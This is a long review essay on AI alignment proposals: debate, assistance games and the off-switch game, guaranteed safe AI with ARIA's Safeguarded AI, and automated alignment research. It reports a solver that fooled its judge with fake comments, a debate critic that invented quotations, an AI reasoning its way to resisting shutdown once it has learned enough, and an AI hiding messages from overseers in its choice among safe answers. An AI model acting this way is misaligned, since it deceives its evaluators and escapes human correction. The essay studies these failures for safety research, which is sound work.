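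An honest prover also needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Even if a sixth of all the studies are badly flawed, most of the rest will still favour the drug. A conclusion that depends on 100 separate claims all being true is much less stable, because small doubts about each claim add up, as the helpers' mistakes do in a large tree.

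Many safety claims are of the second kind, because a tunnel or a chip is safe only if it has none of the possible faults. The protocol rejects a true claim that has no stable argument. That is the safe way to fail, but a company that asked whether its design was safe might never get a yes. Buhl and colleagues don't know how often research questions have stable answers, and the evidence box for that claim is one of those left blank.

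The last large gap is the judge. In most debates a model that imitates human judgement would stand in for a person, so the sketch depends on people judging well and the model imitating them faithfully. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but a consistent bias towards one kind of argument would not. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. A judge who sees only one part would miss the contradiction, and the prover-estimator protocol doesn't prevent this.

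### What happens with real judges

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they want to hear. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with 507 people. Each had to choose between two statements about a little-known technology, one true and one false. The researchers designed the experiment so that about half would start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements.

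Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single model argued for one statement and answered questions, the share fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The difference suggests that people can change their minds for good reasons, but guessing would have been right half the time. If developers had used the debate verdicts to train a system, more than four in ten rewards would have gone to the wrong answer. Groups of judges did better, with weighted voting raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions, but that improvement could easily be due to chance.

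Results were mixed when AI models were the judges. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 85 to 79 per cent, although that drop might be due to chance. A company that followed the sketch would have to test its own judge, because results from another model might not apply.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, stronger models solved programming and logic problems while weaker models judged the solutions, with or without a critic. In three of five pairs of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the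 judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Further rounds of argument added nothing. Elasky and colleagues note that they tested only one of the things the safety case needs, a more accurate training signal.

Google DeepMind used debate during training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). A model learned to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its answers without seeing the correct ones. With no critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by adding comments made to look like the judge's own. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions included such comments. The judge's scores kept rising while the answers got worse.

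The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model that trained on the correct answers. The difference the critic made to peak accuracy is small. It matters more that accuracy with the critic stayed high after the peak, since developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. Some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was criticising. In early trials with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. The researchers fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, but they expect judges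 to be fooled unless developers restrict debaters similarly. But a short limit might stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

These experiments support part of the sketch's second claim by showing that debate can make a weak judge's rewards more accurate. They don't show that both debaters become honest. They all used questions with known answers, and none involved anything close to two weeks of research. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's consistent biases.

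### Replies to the sketch

The institute (UK AISI) also posted the sketch on a forum, where several researchers questioned it. One argued that it moves most of the difficulty into the exploration guarantee. A complete guarantee would have to cover anything the system knows that people could verify, including a secret password that it would never find by trial and error. The critic thought getting a system to reveal all of that would be almost as hard as aligning it, but that weaker guarantees were very feasible for systems of limited ability, the kind the sketch is about. But debaters would probably keep improving with more training, so developers might not know when they had trained them enough.

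Another commenter expected the system to get around the arrangement. The debaters might cooperate with the model that imitates human judges, or persuade a real person to let them out. Even if they didn't, two superhuman debaters might compete to manipulate the judge instead of explaining difficult truths. One author agreed that the fourth claim, about the low-stakes setting, was the weakest part, and said they had treated it as a stopgap while working on the rest. The author was also unsure whether honesty would win, but thought debates about ever smaller claims would help, because a debater can lose over one inconsistency and can't bury it among other arguments.

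Wei Dai, who compared the five success stories, worried about questions unlike any the judges have faced. People handle such questions slowly, through something like philosophy, and can easily accept a bad argument that is then hard to dislodge. Irving replied that the team was looking for rules under which the system reports uncertainty when a debate strays too far from what people judge well. In a later reply, Irving apparently also made a comparison with Newtonian physics, which is wrong at very high speeds but reliable within limits that people can learn. Keeping a system to questions within such limits would make it less capable. Dai had asked how competitive the team wanted its systems to be, and Irving's approach works only if nobody needs answers beyond those limits to keep up with less careful rivals.

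Charlie Steiner asked why anyone needs debate if people are already good enough judges. An author answered that people can often recognise a flaw they couldn't have found, and that judging one small claim is easier and quicker than judging a whole paper. The review of the program change shows both advantages. They are harder to see in another commenter's example, deciding whether to release the next version of an AI system. The answer depends on how the whole world will react, and there may be no single fact, like a library's version, that settles it.

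A more supportive commenter urged the team to decide early which research or strategy questions it would ask such a system, because the system could also speed up work on more dangerous AI, and there might be little time to choose once it existed. This request is similar to what Yudkowsky asked Bob. The two sample questions partly meet it, since they show what the agent would do day to day. But a company could get excellent answers to both and still not know how to align its next model.

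## Assistance games, complete mathematics on small tasks

Buhl and colleagues keep value judgements out of their research agent's work, whereas Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from them. In the approach associated with him, a machine tries to give a person what they want without knowing exactly what that is. It treats the person's behaviour as evidence of what they want, so it has a reason to ask before acting and to let the person switch it off.

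### A goal that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot. The game has a set of situations, a set of actions for each player, and rules for how the actions change the situation. A parameter, θ, describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on θ, and both try to maximize the total. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game because "cooperative" already had another meaning in game theory, as *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* explains.

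When a human and a robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot her preferences. In one example, they make staples and paperclips. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the human and a paperclip 0.49. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51.

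The reader can follow every step of this task, including how the robot interprets each of the human's choices. But the stakes are tiny, and the human can't correct the robot once it starts, so if it misinterprets her choice, she gets 90 of the wrong item.

### The off-switch result

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the human can intervene. A robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth u to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows u, but the robot doesn't.

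Acting at once is worth the average of u over everything the robot thinks possible, written E[u]. Without the human, the robot can therefore expect max(E[u], 0) at best. If it waits, a human who judges correctly allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative. The result is max(u, 0) in every case, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u and never less than 0, its average can't be less than E[u] or 0 either:

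E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

Deferring to the human is therefore never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether u is positive or negative.

For example, suppose u is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The table varies the robot's confidence and the human's judgement but keeps the bad outcome at −20.

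| Robot's probability of +10 | Human's judgement | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | Always right | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60 per cent | Wrong 10 per cent of the time | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 60 per cent | A coin toss | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 95 per cent | Always right | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95 per cent | Wrong 10 per cent of the time | 8.5 | 0 | 8.45 |
| 100 per cent | Wrong 10 per cent of the time | 10 | 0 | 9 |

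### What the result relies on

The human has to judge well. With the original probabilities, deferring to the human remains the robot's best choice until the human is wrong about 43 per cent of the time. An expert assessing a drug design too complicated to follow might be wrong nearly half the time. The robot would then switch itself off, which is safe but doesn't produce the drug. For work that people can't judge unaided, the person at the switch would need help from something like amplification or debate.

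A confident robot tolerates far fewer human mistakes. At 95 per cent confidence, it will act without permission even if the human is wrong only one time in ten. Sometimes that is right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But the same calculation would lead an overconfident car to ignore a competent adult.

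In the table, the human errs equally often whether the action is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a human who errs mainly when little is at stake, which makes deferring to the human more attractive for dangerous actions. Buhl and colleagues hoped for the same pattern in their debate judges, but a complicated danger may be harder to judge than a trivial one.

The robot must also assign some probability to the truth. In the last row, the robot is certain that the action is good, so it acts at once. If the real chance of harm is still 40 per cent, the average result is −2. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

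*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic problem that a person may have no utility function, or consistent scale of how much they value each outcome. An assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not the possibility that they have none. Someone may want a cigarette and also want to stop smoking, and more observation won't necessarily show which wish the robot should serve.

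Finally, the human must be the robot's only source of information about u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the second row, deferring is worth 4.6, but ignoring the human would be worth 6 if the robot could find out u for certain by itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the robot's access to information as a separate condition for deference, along with its uncertainty and the human's judgement.

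### A machine that has learned enough

MIRI built its main objection on this last weakness. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that has wrongly learned to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, but the AI needs them only to learn the colour. Once they say red, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

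Russell replied to the post that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. A properly designed AI would start by treating a very wide range of goals as possible and narrow them down gradually, while acting cautiously and asking permission. Resisting shutdown in order to keep observing is also an action, so the off-switch result applies to it. People might object if the AI was using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, so it should ask them unless it already knows what they would decide. Russell sees no problem if the observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

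Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't have to be certain to stop asking. It stops once it expects no more evidence worth getting, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave that average far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that people could trust, but they still couldn't switch it off to correct a mistake in the rule.

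Astral Codex Ten suggests that the disagreement comes down to whether the AI could end up with a wrong picture of human values that nobody can correct. That seems right, and the answer probably depends on the task. Suppose the designers of a drug-making AI list the harms that patients might care about but forget harm to an unborn child. The AI learns everything it can about the listed harms and becomes confident in a drug that causes birth defects. When a doctor tries to switch it off, the AI can only interpret this as a mistake, because nothing on its list would justify it. Russell's reply works if the list is complete, but he doesn't explain how designers would know it is.

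He also argues that if the AI's final goal is only 0.1 per cent off, people still get at least 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had. But this measures the error by its consequences, which could be very large for the patients even if the only mistake is one line missing from a list of harms.

### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. Most had around ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting certain objects on a small grid. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a much faster way to calculate solutions and applies it to somewhat larger problems.

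*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) seems to have the largest task so far, at least by number of possible goals. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a transparent blueprint that the AI assistant can't see. Both can move around a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 spaces and place or break blocks. Each correct change earns them a point and each incorrect one loses them a point. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, far too many for the assistant to consider one by one.

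A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped a little. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

Their solution separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each space and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves before choosing one, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess. It trains by helping a simulated person. To build this simulated person, the researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions, and combined imitation of these recordings with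 planning.

The simulated person completed 90 per cent of a house alone, using 245 block changes. The person and the assistant together completed 92.6 per cent, and the person made 179 changes. The assistant built about a quarter of the house. Another assistant, trained to imitate people, built less than 3 per cent.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested both assistants with people. After one practice build, each participant built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with each assistant, and with an expert human helper. On average, participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating one and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer block changes with the new assistant than alone.

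In one case, the assistant built the walls too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant worked out the right height and removed the others. The assistant treated the correction as evidence about the goal, which is how the theory is meant to work. The mistake was also easy to fix, because removing a wrong block takes one action. The game has no off switch, so the experiment doesn't test the off-switch result directly.

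The researchers also had two advantages that a high-stakes task might not offer. The assistant could learn what people tend to build from a collection of houses, and the researchers had a blueprint that determined the exact score for every block, which nobody has for a drug that is safe for every patient.

### Work in 2026

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested treating a conversation with a language model as an assistance game, in which each message is a move. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built something similar in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their assistant estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its work, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is better than acting immediately.

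In one test, it planned meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. It satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as an assistant fine-tuned to ask them, which satisfied 44 per cent. The score counts every preference equally, so giving dairy to a user with a severe allergy would count no more than serving the drinks late. A language model played the user, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call tests with real people an important next step.

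*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows how a robot can ignore a person whose judgement is perfect. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes, A or B, and have already put one block on top of another. For shape A, the person's only good move is to put the next block at the side. For shape B, the side and the top are equally good. In one example, the robot starts out 70 per cent sure that the person wants B, but the person wants A and places a block at the side. If the robot assumes that people choose moves as though they were working alone, its probability for A rises from 30 to only 46 per cent, so it completes B, as it would have done if the person had put the block on top.

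Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot assume the person chose the move partly to send a message. One block at the side then reveals the goal. They prove this works for a class of games in which one move can distinguish all the goals, but exact solutions are generally intractable.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-wrote, gives efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant who play many rounds together. In the long run, the pair earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The guarantee covers the total over many rounds, so it suits a low-stakes setting. The person also has to follow an algorithm, which may be hard in an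 emergency.

### A task with more at stake

No published assistance game appears to treat a high-stakes task as completely as Laidlaw and colleagues treat house-building. The toddler's car example involves a serious task, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it only to show why a robot shouldn't always defer. Astral Codex Ten describes a babysitting robot that normally takes the children to the park on Saturdays. One week the park is on fire, and their mother barricades the door and screams at the robot not to go. The robot concludes that she doesn't want the children at the park and stays home.

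This is the easy version, because the mother knows about the fire and is there to block the door. If she is at work, the robot has to decide whether to call her about smoke in the distance, and what to do if she doesn't answer. For this, its designers would have to give it probabilities for what she wants and how she would react to each danger, including dangers she has never thought about. They would also have to decide how to weigh disturbing her against a child being injured, and test the robot with real parents who are tired, distracted or wrong about the risk.

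## Guaranteed safe AI, proofs about physical systems

The designers of the babysitting robot could also try to prove in advance that it will almost never lead a child into danger. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Russell, propose proofs of this kind for AI in general. They want AI in critical roles to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they don't think testing alone can show that it meets them. For example, testers evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day.

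### A model, a specification and a verifier

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI, or an action it proposes, against both. It produces either a proof that the specification holds or an upper limit on the probability that the specification is violated. Nobody has to understand the AI, because its proposals take effect only if they pass the check. Proponents call this arrangement a gatekeeper.

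Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which is a proof short enough for a person to read. Ordinary tests are at levels 1 and 2. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where engineers know how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not yet covered.

A world model doesn't have to be exact. Nora Ammann, another co-author, gives the example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. If that is always true, it can support a proof even though it doesn't give the actual temperature. Researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it allows for everything that can happen and usually some things that can't.

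If the model may be wrong, the guarantee weakens with time. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will do so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a modelling error at each, the guarantee is 99.999 per cent for one second but only about 96.5 per cent for an hour's drive. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest short guarantees that engineers or the system must renew. This helps only if the model is checked against reality before each renewal, since otherwise the same small risks add up.

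They sketch eight uses:

| Task | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code into another language | Permitted inputs and what an attacker can do | Same behaviour as the original, without listed types of security flaw |
| Driving a car | Traffic scenarios, road users, weather | A ranked set of driving rules |
| Helping in the home | Home layouts and the robot's limits | Do the chores and harm nobody |
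| Diagnosing disease | The human body and its environment | Precise diagnosis and effective treatment |
| Running a data centre | Shared computers and secured hardware | Efficient, lawful and secure use |
| Replacing old software | The old code's intended function | The same function without bugs |
| Screening DNA orders | How molecular structure relates to disease | Refuse sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins, accept useful ones |
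| Stabilising the climate | The climate under different interventions | A stable climate and healthy ecosystems |

The specification for translating code is already close to a mathematical statement, but nobody could yet give a verifier the goal of "precise diagnosis". Most of the sketches are only a few lines long, and the one for driving is the most detailed.

### A car and a child on a scooter

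The car's specification is a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others. For instance, avoiding a collision might rank above staying in lane. The world model covers the car's own components, other road users and their behaviour, the road, the time of day, the weather, and what people want. Experts write some of the model, and the rest comes from data. The proof is about the car as a whole, so it can use a definition of a collision, which engineers can write, without needing a mathematical definition of recognising a pedestrian correctly, which nobody can give.

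Suppose the model limits pedestrians to 3 metres per second in any direction. A pedestrian is standing 5 metres from the car's path, and the car will pass in 1.5 seconds. In the model, the pedestrian can cover at most 4.5 metres by then, so the verifier approves. But the pedestrian is a child on a scooter, who can move at 5 metres per second and cover 7.5 metres in that time. The car may hit the child even though the proof contains no mistake.

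The designers could raise the limit to 10 metres per second. The car would then have to slow down whenever anyone is within 15 metres, which on a city street is nearly all the time. The researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the 2024 paper, doubts that anyone can find models for such settings that are both sound and useful.

In case the model is wrong, the paper proposes a monitor that checks whether the model's assumptions still hold while the car is driving. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with fewer rules to follow and a model that assumes less about the road. Ammann describes one version in which the main controller may act only while the backup could still bring the car to safety. The verifier then needs to check only a couple of time steps ahead.

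In the scooter case, the monitor would detect the child's speed and the backup would brake, but the car would stop in time only if it was far enough away when the child set off. The backup's more cautious assumption about a child's speed therefore has to limit how the car drives before any child appears, so a backup eases the trade-off between safety and usefulness but doesn't remove it.

Engineers have built parts of this, such as world models for aircraft and car controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues also report some success with Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenarios. But *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) points out that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

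### Power grids, and a programme that changed course

Dalrymple designed the largest attempt to put the approach into practice, Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), suggested four early uses: balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials, and allocating capacity in 5G phone networks. ARIA aimed to demonstrate at least one of these, or something similar, by the end of the programme.

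Balancing supply and demand on the electricity grid costs the UK's National Grid over £3 billion a year, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*. Operators don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable energy is available. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes an ARIA-funded project that aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. AI agents could learn to do this, but grid operators won't adopt them without safety guarantees.

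A neural network that controls a grid may be too complicated for a direct proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann suggests having AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of the system a number that always falls as the system settles.

The British grid should run at a frequency of 50 hertz. In a toy model of it, the controller halves any deviation x from that frequency every second. If the function is x², its value after one second is (x/2)², a quarter of what it was, so it keeps falling and the frequency returns to 50 hertz. The same principle applies to a real grid, which has a huge number of variables. However, the certificate covers only the disturbances in the model. If the model allows for one power station failing at a time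 and two fail together, the frequency could drop too fast for the controller to correct.

Ammann also considers an AI that hides messages in its answers. If thousands of schedules for the grid are equally safe, an untrustworthy AI could send a signal through its choice among them. Requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one would prevent this, because the AI could then only give that answer or refuse. Few grid problems are likely to have only one correct schedule, so operators would probably need Ammann's weaker alternative, which limits how much information the choice can carry.

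*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) described nine teams working on safety-critical uses. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of the physical projects, but let teams in the first finish their work.

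Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, together worth £22 million, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann still lists grids, medical devices and supply chains for later, but the programme ends in late 2027. The drug supply-chain team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how drugs get to patients. It is working with companies on AI tools, but ARIA reports none in use with a safety guarantee.

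ARIA dropped the second phase before anyone had tried it, so the decision isn't evidence that the physical uses are impossible. The agency cited the speed of AI progress and the urgency of defending against AI-assisted hacking. Ammann also now considers timely international agreement less likely, which affects the whole proposal because the original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper. The programme now focuses largely on using AI to make other systems harder to attack, rather than on making a powerful AI safe to use on a task.

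Software is also an easier place to start, because the computer follows exact rules that people wrote. In an earlier American programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including when it ran on a helicopter that can carry a crew. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs didn't cover.

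### Can anyone prove that a DNA order is safe?

Dickson criticizes both Dalrymple and colleagues and the stronger claims of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whose *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to set exact limits on what an AI may do. Dickson replies that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the design had no internal errors, not that the rover would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail on the way.

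Dickson's main test case is screening DNA orders. A laboratory sends a sequence to a company, which has to decide whether making it could cause a disaster. Dickson argues that to predict precisely what a new virus would do, the company would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds similarly estimates in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

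The published replies change the task to make it easier. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, answers that the specification can include a probability of harm, so nobody has to prove the risk is zero. This correction is fair, but the company would still need a biological model good enough to justify that probability.

Ammann would replace the full simulation with a narrower question, whether a virus can get into a human cell. The company would pair every protein the virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect people. The test would wrongly flag some useful gene therapies. For flagged sequences, Ammann suggests developing antibodies in advance, and refusing to make any sequence for which no antibody works. Ammann accepts that all this is too hard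 at present.

This is a much better worked example than the few lines in the original paper, because a reader can see what the company would check and what it would do next. It also shows that a narrower specification leaves out some harms. A virus that kills wheat would pass, as would a gene that makes a bacterium resistant to antibiotics, since neither helps anything enter a human cell.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro explains that he and Tegmark had in mind a synthesis machine that provably makes only the sequences on a list drawn up by a biosafety board, which avoids the biology altogether. Designers could probably achieve most of this with current methods, because comparing a sequence with a list is simple, although they would also have to stop people from tampering with the machine. The proof would cover only the machine, so the safety of the sequences would depend on the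 board's judgement. Researchers who invent a new sequence every week would have to wait for approval each time.

One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* explains why a list is so much easier. Programmers can prove that their own software does what they intended. It is far harder to prove that the software will never harm something else, because the proof would have to cover every way the rest of the world can break. For example, the software might send an innocent-looking series of requests that sets off an unknown bug in a distant database.

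Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that their machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and hardware that reveals tampering. That seems feasible for a DNA synthesiser, though someone would still have to inspect how the factory built it.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a complaint similar to the one about Bob's oracle. He says that when advocates discuss whether the approach is feasible, they talk about closed, well-understood domains, which exclude anything involving ordinary language, but when they discuss why it matters, they say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He concedes that these are often different advocates. Ammann recommends the approach for grids, supply chains and research processes, but not for chatbots, whose possible conversations are too varied to specify formally. Another commenter asked what share of economically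 valuable work that leaves. Advocates need to answer this question to show that the approach can be competitive.

Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, proposed Scientist AI in 2025. It is meant to help with scientific research, including AI safety, and to check other AI agents' actions by estimating how likely they are to cause harm. Given a DNA order, it would consider many biological theories and estimate the probability of harm, and the company could refuse any order above a set limit. According to *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Safeguarded AI puts much more emphasis on a certificate than Scientist AI does. A regulator could check a certificate independently, but would have to trust Scientist AI's estimate or test it against known cases. Critics argue that it is easy to turn a system built only to answer questions into an agent by running it in a loop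 with access to tools.

### Better proofs and the same assumptions

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably get better at proving things, and Omohundro cited experts who expected it to reach the level of a human PhD by 2026. In October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Earlier that month OpenAI had posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 45 per cent of them with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

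For software, success rates vary widely with the programming language. *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* (Ehrenborg, 2026) reports that language models given only a specification could write a program and prove it correct in 82 per cent of cases in Dafny and 27 per cent in Lean. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) had presented the same figures in November 2025, so current models can probably do much better.

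This removes much of the work the approach requires. Verified software used to be rare because experts had to write the proofs by hand, and Ehrenborg notes that checking a single function in a real cryptography library can still take an expert days. Making proofs easier to produce also makes more cautious world models practical, because the verifier can work through far more possibilities.

A theorem in mathematics is finished once someone has stated it correctly and proved it, but a theorem about a physical system also depends on assumptions about the world. In the car example, the theorem begins "if pedestrians move at no more than 3 metres per second", and an AI that proves the rest has not shown that this assumption is true. Someone has to observe how fast people move in the street, including children on scooters. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations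 for AI Safety* that some limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, in which case better provers won't remove them.

A more capable AI could make a bad specification more dangerous. If it searches millions of plans for the most profitable one that passes the check, it is more likely to find one that passes only because the designers forgot something. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this, and suggest using AI to find cases where two candidate specifications conflict, so that people can decide which is right. In a 2026 plan, Ammann likewise expects people to concentrate on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving. The plan includes work on tools to help them find hidden assumptions.

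### A bet about a lock

A bet is the clearest public test of whether the approach can handle a physical object. *Provably Safe AI* (2024), by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, proposed several projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would produce such a lock and proof, and one of the proponents, apparently Goldhaber, accepted.

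Hatfield-Dodds wins unless, by the end of 2026, there is a verified lock design that rules out picking and allows for at least a thousand different keys, with at least three working copies. The proponent wins if experts have credibly tried and failed to pick the lock by the end of 2027. The proponent later put their chance of winning below 10 per cent, because no relevant physical project had started in the previous six months. With less than a month to go before the first deadline, Hatfield-Dodds will very probably win. That would mainly show that nobody had seriously tried to build the lock, which is weaker evidence than someone picking a verified lock would be.

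Before the two sides had agreed on terms, one person asked what would count as picking the lock, and whether a specially built device would be allowed. Another participant replied that finding a good definition was a large part of the difficulty. For example, a designer might prove that no thin tool can reach the pins inside the lock, but a thief could still move them with a magnet.

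## Automated alignment research as the named task

Nobody seriously tried to build the lock, and alignment researchers have many other ideas that nobody has had time to test. Several AI companies hope that AI will do this work. Their answer to the question Yudkowsky asked Bob is that they would use an aligned AI for alignment research.

### The plan since 2022

In August 2022, OpenAI published a three-part plan to train AI with human feedback, train AI to help people evaluate other AI, and finally train AI to do alignment research. In July 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a team that would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and the team hoped to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders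 left in May 2024, and Leike joined Anthropic.

In October 2025 OpenAI set targets of building an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, reported that the company said it had built the intern, which does menial tasks. The targets cover AI research in general, and alignment is only one part of that.

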